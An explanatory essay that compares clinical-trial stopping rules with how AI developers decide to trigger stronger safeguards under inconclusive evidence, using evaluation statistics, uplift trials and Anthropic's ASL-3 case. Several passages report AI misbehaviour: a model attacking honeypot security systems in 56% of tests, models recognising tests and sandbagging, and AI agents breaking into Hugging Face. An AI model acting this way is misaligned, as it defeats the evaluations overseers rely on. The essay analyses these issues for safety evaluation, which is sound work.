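# Stopping rules for triggering stronger AI safeguards under inconclusive evidence

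## The decision, and why clinical trials are a useful comparison

A stopping rule sets out in advance what evidence will justify halting an activity or changing its course. The best-known examples come from clinical trials, where researchers decide beforehand how strong an early result must be to end the trial early, then check the results as it runs. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models, now face a similar decision. They have promised to put stronger protections around a model once it could give real help with certain catastrophic acts, such as making a biological weapon. But they often have to decide how to release a new model before anyone can be sure whether it has that ability.

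### Thresholds, safeguards and tests

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of ChatGPT's developer, sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a weapon without human intervention. The framework is concerned with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people,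 or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent policy for the Claude models, sets a similar threshold at systems that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

Safeguards are the protections around a model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round those refusals. It can also monitor how people use the model, or restrict the riskiest functions to customers it has vetted. Separately, the developer has to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the other protections. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the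 Critical level it also requires them during development, and it has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. To estimate how much a determined attacker could get out of a model, its testers use a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, with the most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance the score at which the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or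 ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies, attacks by human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top leadership decides.

A test score above a cutoff does not by itself establish that a model has passed a threshold. The thresholds are described in words, and OpenAI decides whether a model has met one by judging all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic goes further and says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will decide this.

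OpenAI also gets the evidence in stages. If it expects that a model could pose a severe risk before it is released, it tests a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Training then continues, so the finished model may be more capable than the checkpoint. Automated results on the release version come next, and expert studies take longer. After release, users find better ways to prompt the model and connect it to other software, which is why OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Incidents during testing or public use provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that the company received within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. The first was preliminary signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached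 the Critical level in cybersecurity. The other was a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

### Four possible outcomes

The developer either escalates, meaning it applies the stronger safeguards, or keeps the existing ones. The model either needs the stronger safeguards or does not.

| | The model needs stronger safeguards | The model does not need them |
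|---|---|---|
| The developer escalates | Right escalation | False alarm: users and developer bear the cost of protections that prevent nothing |
| The developer does not escalate | Miss: a dangerous ability sits behind protections meant for a weaker model | Right clearance |

The developer knows which row it is in and has to estimate the column. Evidence is inconclusive when it fits both columns tolerably well.

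OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of escalations that involve a dangerous model, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, so misses lower it. Better tests can improve both. With existing tests, a developer can mostly only trade one kind of error for the other, because lowering the bar for escalation means missing fewer dangerous models but escalating for more harmless ones. In May 2025, Anthropic accepted the risk of a false alarm when it escalated as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed stronger safeguards.

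### Trials and their monitoring boards

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. In a large trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to either the new treatment or a control group, which gets a placebo or the existing standard of care. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. The sponsor, often a drug company or a public agency, starts the trial and is responsible for it. Such a trial can run for years, and the events researchers count, such as heart attacks or deaths, happen a few at a time. An interim look is an analysis made before all the planned data are in.

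Someone has to check a trial's results while it is still running, because waiting until the end can lead to avoidable deaths. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) gives the extreme case of a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. The difference would have been clear long before the end, and most of those deaths could have been prevented.

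In many trials the task falls to a monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews the accumulating data. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), calls it a data monitoring committee (DMC); it is also commonly called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). The sponsor sets up the board, but its members should have no part in running the trial and no significant financial connection with the sponsor beyond their fee. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Monitoring Committees*, the opening chapter of their casebook *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006), say that a board needs specialists in the disease and one or two experts in trial design and statistics. Many boards also have an ethicist or a patient advocate. Boards for long trials typically meet every six to twelve months, or after a set number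 of patients or events. The sponsor and the investigators can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment. In the closed session, the members compare outcomes between the treatment groups. Often only they and the statistician who prepared the figures see this comparison. The board then recommends that the sponsor continue the trial, change it, suspend it until some uncertainty is resolved, or end it. Most often it recommends continuing. The sponsor makes the final decision.

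A board may recommend stopping early for three main reasons.

The first is benefit. If the new treatment is clearly better, patients in the control group should get it, and so should patients outside the trial. But an early lead may be luck. Researchers conventionally accept a result when a useless treatment would have had no more than a 5% chance of producing one as strong. That figure holds for a single analysis, and DeMets and colleagues point out that a team applying the same test at two looks has about an 8% chance of wrongly accepting a useless treatment, rising to about 14% at five looks. Boards therefore use stopping boundaries, which are values fixed in advance that the evidence must reach at an interim look to justify stopping. Statisticians have formulas for setting these boundaries so that the overall risk of error stays at the level the designers chose.

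The second reason to stop a trial is that the treatment is hurting people. Boards usually require less evidence for this than for stopping because the treatment works, and the FDA considers that appropriate in most cases. Harm can still be hard to detect. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics already have more heart attacks than other people, so a board can't tell whether the drug caused any particular attack. It can only check whether patients on the drug are having more attacks than those in the other group.

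The third reason to stop a trial is futility, which means the trial has become very unlikely to show the benefit it was designed to detect, even if it runs to the end. Continuing would use up money and expose patients to a treatment that probably does nothing. The main risk of stopping for futility is giving up on a treatment that works. DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, adds that information from outside the trial can also justify stopping, for instance when another study has already answered the question.

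Of these, stopping for harm is the most similar to the decision to escalate safeguards. Both require deciding how much evidence of danger is enough to act on, and in both, wrongly deciding not to act leaves people at risk. But escalation is usually the milder step, because the model can stay in use with the new safeguards while testing continues.

### Where the two practices came from

Monitoring boards grew out of the Coronary Drug Project, a large American study that began enrolling in 1965 and compared five drugs with a placebo in 8,341 heart attack survivors at 53 clinics. Its funder, the National Heart Institute, was unsure how best to organise a study of that size and commissioned a report, which a committee under Bernard Greenberg delivered in 1967. The Greenberg Report recommended oversight by senior experts who were not contributing data to the study, and a mechanism for ending a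 study early. According to the FDA, the concern was that people closely involved in a trial might not be able to review its interim results objectively.

In April 1968 the study's advisory board recommended that the Project's investigators stop receiving results as they came in, and that a separate safety committee review them instead. That first committee was hardly independent by later standards. According to DeMets and colleagues, its original members included staff of the funder and of the data centre, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, and one outside statistician; other outsiders joined later. The institute later used such committees in essentially all its cooperative trials, and the drug industry adopted them more widely from the 1990s. The law requires few of these committees. US regulations require one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot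 give consent.

Frontier safety frameworks are much younger. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind (2025), which also has a framework, says it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary, but governments have begun to legislate in the same area. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May relating its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to a code of practice under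 the European Union's AI Act.

Clinical trials have moved toward rules set in advance, while Anthropic has moved away from them. Ellenberg recounts that early trials had no generally accepted numerical criteria for stopping, and that investigators who looked at their own data often stopped as soon as a result first appeared significant. Statisticians developed formal guidelines during the 1970s and 1980s. *Early methodological developments for clinical trials* traces that research back to the Greenberg Report's call for periodic review. Anthropic began with evaluations specified in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can overlook new risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board of directors to approve them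 beforehand.

### How well the comparison fits

In both settings, people are already taking the drug or using the model while evidence about it accumulates. Whoever is in charge must act on partial results, and waiting for better ones also has consequences. The organisation that decides also has a stake in the answer. A drug company wants its treatment to succeed, and an AI developer wants to release its model. DeMets and colleagues would exclude anyone with a financial or intellectual interest in a trial's outcome from the board's deliberations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can conflict with its immediate competitive and commercial priorities, and its chief executive and a designated member of staff normally make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the committee that reviews the test results consists of insiders. A trial sponsor also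 makes the final decision, but it takes advice from outsiders who have usually seen data that it has not.

The two cases also differ greatly. A trial has a control group, but a developer has no matching population without the model. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, while developers release a new model every few months. Patients in a trial have normally agreed to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, whereas an attack that a model made possible could kill people who had never used it.

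## Choose the measurements and find out how noisy they are

A stopping boundary is a number, so the evidence has to be a number too. In a clinical trial, that number comes from the primary endpoint, the one outcome the researchers have agreed to judge the treatment by. Before anyone sees results, they write down the outcome and how and when they will measure it, and use it to calculate how many patients they need. Choosing a single outcome limits the role of luck. A useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing a conventional test on one outcome, but about a 64% chance of passing on at least one of 20 unrelated outcomes. A developer that runs 20 tests of dangerous ability and then decides which one matters has the same problem, whichever result it was hoping for.

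### An endpoint for each kind of threshold

Few developers have specified anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Someone therefore has to derive the endpoint from the threshold's wording.

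OpenAI's High threshold in biology, like Anthropic's, concerns the help a model gives to people with only basic training. The most direct measurement compares the share of such people who complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model to the share who complete them without it. The tasks must be harmless but require the same skills as harmful ones. These studies take months, so developers rely on written questions about laboratory problems. A high score on those questions doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's answers.

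OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A usable endpoint for the first could be the number of systems, from a list fixed beforehand, that the model breaks into unaided within a set budget. The developer would have to say how many systems count as "many".

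Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to numerical, but measurements against it can still be inconclusive. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets the threshold when AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent months inside Anthropic estimating a similar ratio. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. The threshold is in the middle of that interval. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, while Anthropic had said that same week that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Independent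 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Misbehaviour is a tendency, so the natural endpoint is how often a model does something forbidden when it has the chance. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation into "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them with its safeguards off in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did.

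### Few tasks and repeated runs

Each of these measurements has a margin of error that depends mostly on the number of tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 decisions taken from real laboratory records and graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task once and passed 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%. That result could not have shown whether the model was above or below a boundary of 45%. The criteria are not independent, because an agent that misreads a record is likely to fail several at once. If all of the more than 400 criteria had been independent, the interval would have been about 9 points wide instead of 14.

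Testing before a release is often even more limited. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days.

A shortage of tasks widens the interval around the score without pushing the score up or down. A wide interval produces misses if the developer escalates only on proof of danger, and false alarms if it escalates unless the tests clear the model. The remedy is to write more tasks and spread them over the skills that the threshold involves.

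It is much cheaper to run the same tasks again, but that adds less information than it seems to. If a model solves a task once, it will probably solve it again, because some tasks suit it and others don't. Statisticians have long had a correction for this, which they also use in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. It converts the total number of runs into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that the runs are worth:

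effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. ρ is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two results always agree.

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks 20 times, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3. The 2,000 runs give an effective sample size of 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 299 independent runs. If the model succeeds half the time, treating all 2,000 runs as independent would give a 95% margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points, when the true margin is ±5.7. Running each task 100 times, for a total of 10,000 runs, would raise the effective sample size only to 326. More runs of the same tasks could never raise it above 333, the number of tasks divided by the correlation. Spreading the original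 2,000 runs over 200 tasks would raise it to 541.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do in the world, so the correction matters unless a developer cares only about those 100 tasks. Leaving it out makes the interval too narrow. Testers can then mistake an unusually easy or hard set of tasks for proof that the model is above or below the threshold, which makes both false alarms and misses more common. Testers can estimate the correlation from their own results if they run each task at least twice.

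### Errors that more runs will not remove

The errors described so far come from chance, and enough new tasks would shrink them. Other errors bias the score, and doubling the number of tasks makes the score more precise without removing the bias.

Weak elicitation means that testers fail to draw out the best a model can do. It lowers the score, so the error it causes is a miss. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several leading models to help with hard biology questions. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Refusals also lower scores. When the same researchers tested models alone on a long virology task, they counted each refusal as a zero, so the scores reflected willingness as well as ability. Developers can reduce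 these errors by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, and by giving skilled testers enough time. They can also record whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If it was, the model's real ability may be well above the lower bound the testers found.

Contamination can instead cause a false alarm, because a model's score overstates its ability if the answers to the test were in its training data. In a study that compares people with and without a model, though, leaked answers can make the model appear to help less than it does, because people without it can look them up. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online. The usual remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI did so after Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-building, replacing it with 20 software flaws that had come to light between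 June and August 2026. But new tests are often small, and with 20 independent tasks, the margin of error on a success rate near one half is about 22 percentage points either way.

That perfect score also illustrates saturation, when a test has become too easy to tell strong models apart. A saturated test can't show whether a model is just over a threshold or far beyond it, and it can't help rule out danger. One of the researchers behind a laboratory trial of novices, writing for METR (2026), says companies could once help rule out biological risk by pointing to tests on which models did worse than experts. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant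 to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Saturation therefore tends to cause false alarms when a developer must rule out danger to keep its existing safeguards, and misses when a developer waits for proof of danger before strengthening them. Developers can prepare by writing a harder test while models are still failing the current one.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which can be the most damaging source of error in measuring misbehaviour. Suppose a model would break the rules in 10% of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time, however many tests they run. A clean record is misleading for the same reason. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, the usual calculation puts its true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But if it recognised 270 of them,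 only the other 30 count, and the limit rises to about 10%.

OpenAI's honeypot result has this weakness, because a model could score zero by having learned either to respect restrictions or to spot honeypots. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it was not simply giving up, but OpenAI did not report with those results whether Astra had recognised the tests. Comparing the result with the earlier model's 56% doesn't show which explanation is right, because a more capable model may also be better at spotting tests.

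In tests of ability, a model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it also holds back, which is called sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the reasons AI risk is harder to manage than older industrial risks. Recognition and sandbagging both make a model look safer than it is, so they lead to misses. Testers can build tests from records of real use, search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour in runs with and without those signs. The search gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down.

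The last error comes from testing a snapshot that differs from the model the public gets. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September, and its larger study of Anthropic called the snapshot "Model 3 Early". An early snapshot will probably score lower than the final model would, so the developer may miss a threshold crossing. Results can also overstate what the public model can do. OpenAI's published results for Astra describe the version with special access for cybersecurity work, which is more capable than the one most customers get. A developer can rerun a sample of the same tasks on the final version. If it has to decide before that version exists, it can add a margin to the snapshot's score based on how much earlier models improved between snapshot and release.

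### Trials that compare people with and without a model

A human uplift trial compares people who can use a model with people who can't. It is the closest thing in AI testing to a clinical trial, and it measures the outcome that the biological thresholds describe. Early trials were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

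*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run in the summer of 2025 for the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The primary endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

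Four people in the model group and five in the internet group succeeded. The researchers also reported other measurements. In the table below, P is the probability that the model group would show an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the models made no difference.

| Measurement | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
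| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks after the trial | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

People could quote the third row to raise the alarm or the first row to dismiss it. Hong and colleagues had named the first row in advance, so readers know which result to judge the trial by.

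That result is still inconclusive. The interval extends from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but almost nobody succeeded in either group. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The evidence was too weak either to trigger escalation under a rule that required proof of uplift or to clear the models under a rule that required ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

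The endpoint was carefully planned but still needed adjusting. After the trial, but before the analysts learned who had been in which group, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They couldn't know which group the change would favour, so it was unlikely to bias the comparison. An AI developer can likewise change its cutoffs, as long as it does so before it sees the new model's scores.

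Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on written and computer-based tasks. They studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked under one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. This interval doesn't overlap with Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks, although Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers and Hong and colleagues measured completed laboratory work. Whether a rule with "novice uplift" as its endpoint triggered would depend on which of the two it used.

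Later work has made the laboratory result harder to apply to current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The failures were therefore due partly to poor manual technique and partly to bad advice from the models. The 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

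These trials are generally slow. The METR post reports that this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. It proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. That would work only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

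The laboratory endpoint is also only an indirect measure of the harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the risk.

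In AI research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is the gain over an older model on a single task, and the gain over working without AI could be larger.

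### Are AI tests too unlike trial data?

There is a good case against applying trial statistics to measurements like these. The calculations in a trial are sound because researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Evaluation tasks are not a random sample of the problems a weapon-maker would face. The largest errors, such as those from poor elicitation or a model that recognises tests, also do not shrink as results accumulate, and a formal stopping boundary might leave them out while accounting precisely for smaller ones.

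Those errors are just as large when a committee decides by discussing the same scores. If it counts 2,000 runs in full when they are worth 299, it will be overconfident whether or not it uses a stopping boundary. Expert judgement also has errors of its own. Parry and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, whose median forecasts were 30% success without models and 40% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closer, at 8% and 16%, but still expected the models to double the success rate.

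Trial results are also less clear-cut than the objection implies. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and whether they were counted determined whether the cell-culture result was statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The researchers handled this by registering an analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

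None of this proves that a formal rule would do better than a committee, and a badly made rule could do worse. Suppose the boundary is 50% and a model scores 42%, with a margin of 6 points. The model appears to be below the boundary, but if weak elicitation lowered its score by 15 points, it would otherwise have scored 57%. To guard against this, the developer can add a separate allowance for such errors to the rule before testing starts and explain its size. Since weak elicitation, test recognition and early snapshots mostly lower the score, the allowance will usually make the rule more cautious. Some errors can't be estimated well enough to justify a figure. If testers have no idea how many honeypots a model recognised, a clean result on that test should not be enough to clear the model.

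## Decide which way doubt falls

A rule-in trigger escalates only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. A rule-out trigger escalates unless the evidence shows that it has not. Both lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they lead to different decisions when the margin of error around a score includes the threshold, as it often does when the score is close to it.

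### The same results under two rules

Suppose a developer tests a model on independent tasks that resemble steps in a cyberattack. The developer considers a true success rate of 2% tolerable and 8% dangerous, and sets both kinds of trigger at 95% confidence.

Under the rule-out trigger, the developer clears a model only if a dangerous model would do as badly no more than 5% of the time. A dangerous model has a 1.5% chance of failing all 50 tasks (0.92^50), but an 8.3% chance of succeeding at most once. The developer can therefore clear a model with no successes in 50, but not a model with one. A tolerable model has only a 36% chance of failing all 50, so the rule escalates 64% of tolerable models. With 100 tasks, the developer can allow up to three successes, and the share of tolerable models escalated falls to 14%.

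Under the rule-in trigger, the developer escalates only if a tolerable model would score at least as high as the tested model no more than 5% of the time. Meeting that standard takes at least four successes in 50 tasks, and 43% of dangerous models would have fewer than four.

| Independent tasks | Rule-out trigger clears a model with | Tolerable models it escalates | Rule-in trigger escalates a model with | Dangerous models it misses |
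|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no possible result | 100% | 3 or more successes | 79% |
| 50 | 0 successes | 64% | 4 or more | 43% |
| 100 | up to 3 | 14% | 6 or more | 18% |
| 200 | up to 9 | 0.7% | 8 or more | 0.8% |

Each trigger's other error stays below 5% in every row, because the developer set the confidence level to keep it there.

A model with one, two or three successes in 50 tasks would get stronger safeguards under the rule-out trigger and keep its existing ones under the rule-in trigger. About 62% of tolerable models and 41% of dangerous ones would score in that range, so with 50 tasks the choice of trigger often matters more than the result. With 200 tasks, every result gives good evidence that the model's rate is above 2%, below 8%, or both. Eight or nine successes give good evidence of both, and the developer should decide beforehand what to do with such a model.

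A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards has to run more tasks under a rule-out trigger, because a small test leads to escalation even if the model is harmless. Under a rule-in trigger it has an incentive to run fewer, and if it runs none it will never escalate.

A rule-out trigger does not reward strong elicitation, though. Suppose weak elicitation halves a dangerous model's success rate, from 8% to 4%. With 50 tasks, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 1.5% to 13%. With 100 tasks, it rises from 3.7% to 43%, because a longer test more reliably shows that a 4% rate is below 8%. A rule-out trigger therefore needs a standard for how hard testers must try to elicit capabilities, or an allowance for any capabilities they failed to elicit.

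If a model never succeeds in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is the success rate p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Fifty straight failures rule out success rates above about 6%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. By the exact calculation, ruling out 8% takes 36 straight failures, so no result on 20 tasks could clear a model.

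The runs have to be independent. Testers can normally estimate how correlated repeated runs of a task are, but not if every run failed, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to count each task once, however many times they ran it.

### A rule-out trigger for diabetes drugs

The FDA once used a rule-out trigger with explicit numbers. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a pooled analysis of trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%. The FDA had been approving diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar, and most of the trials were too small or too short to show the drugs' effects on the heart. In December 2008, it issued guidance asking companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not unacceptably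 raise the risk to the heart.

The measure was the risk ratio, which is the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company might not need that trial.

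Excluding the second margin takes far more evidence. By the standard formula, if a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to exclude 1.3. Setting the margins in two stages let patients use the drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence. The FDA also warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A trial could rule out the larger danger and still give good evidence of a smaller one, as with the model that had eight or nine successes in 200.

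In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement. The trials run under the old guidance had not found that the new drugs caused more heart attacks or strokes, and several drugs had reduced them, although some trials raised concerns about heart failure. Instead of asking every company to exclude a particular risk ratio, the FDA asked in the new draft for broader safety data, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug and minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

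The rule-out trigger had produced the evidence that justified dropping it. An AI developer would find it harder to relax a trigger this way, because a run of safe diabetes drugs is some reason to expect the next one to be safe, but a run of safe models is less reason to expect the same of the next model if it is more capable than all of them.

### Anthropic's escalation in May 2025

Anthropic used a rule-out trigger with no numerical threshold. At the time, it grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had released all its models under ASL-2, the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Anthropic explained when it announced the change, a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that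 threshold.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger protections. But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if Anthropic had not yet established that the model needed them. The company wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start improving them.

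That model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, including those on acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning. Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. None of this established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and released the model under the higher level as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

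The policy also required Anthropic to check whether Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic ruled that out, but the model was too close to the ASL-3 threshold for the company to rule out ASL-3 as well. A rule-in trigger would have left Opus 4 under ASL-2 while testing continued.

Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and exempted some vetted organisations from certain blocks. It also had more than 100 security controls, including limits on the flow of data out of its systems to make it hard for a thief to copy the very large file of weights unnoticed. The main drawback for users was that the classifiers wrongly blocked some requests, and Anthropic had to pay for a moderate amount of extra computing.

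A developer can also make a precautionary trigger less burdensome by lowering the standard it triggers. In the same month, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anyone who writes a rule-out trigger should therefore specify in advance the safeguards as well as the evidence.

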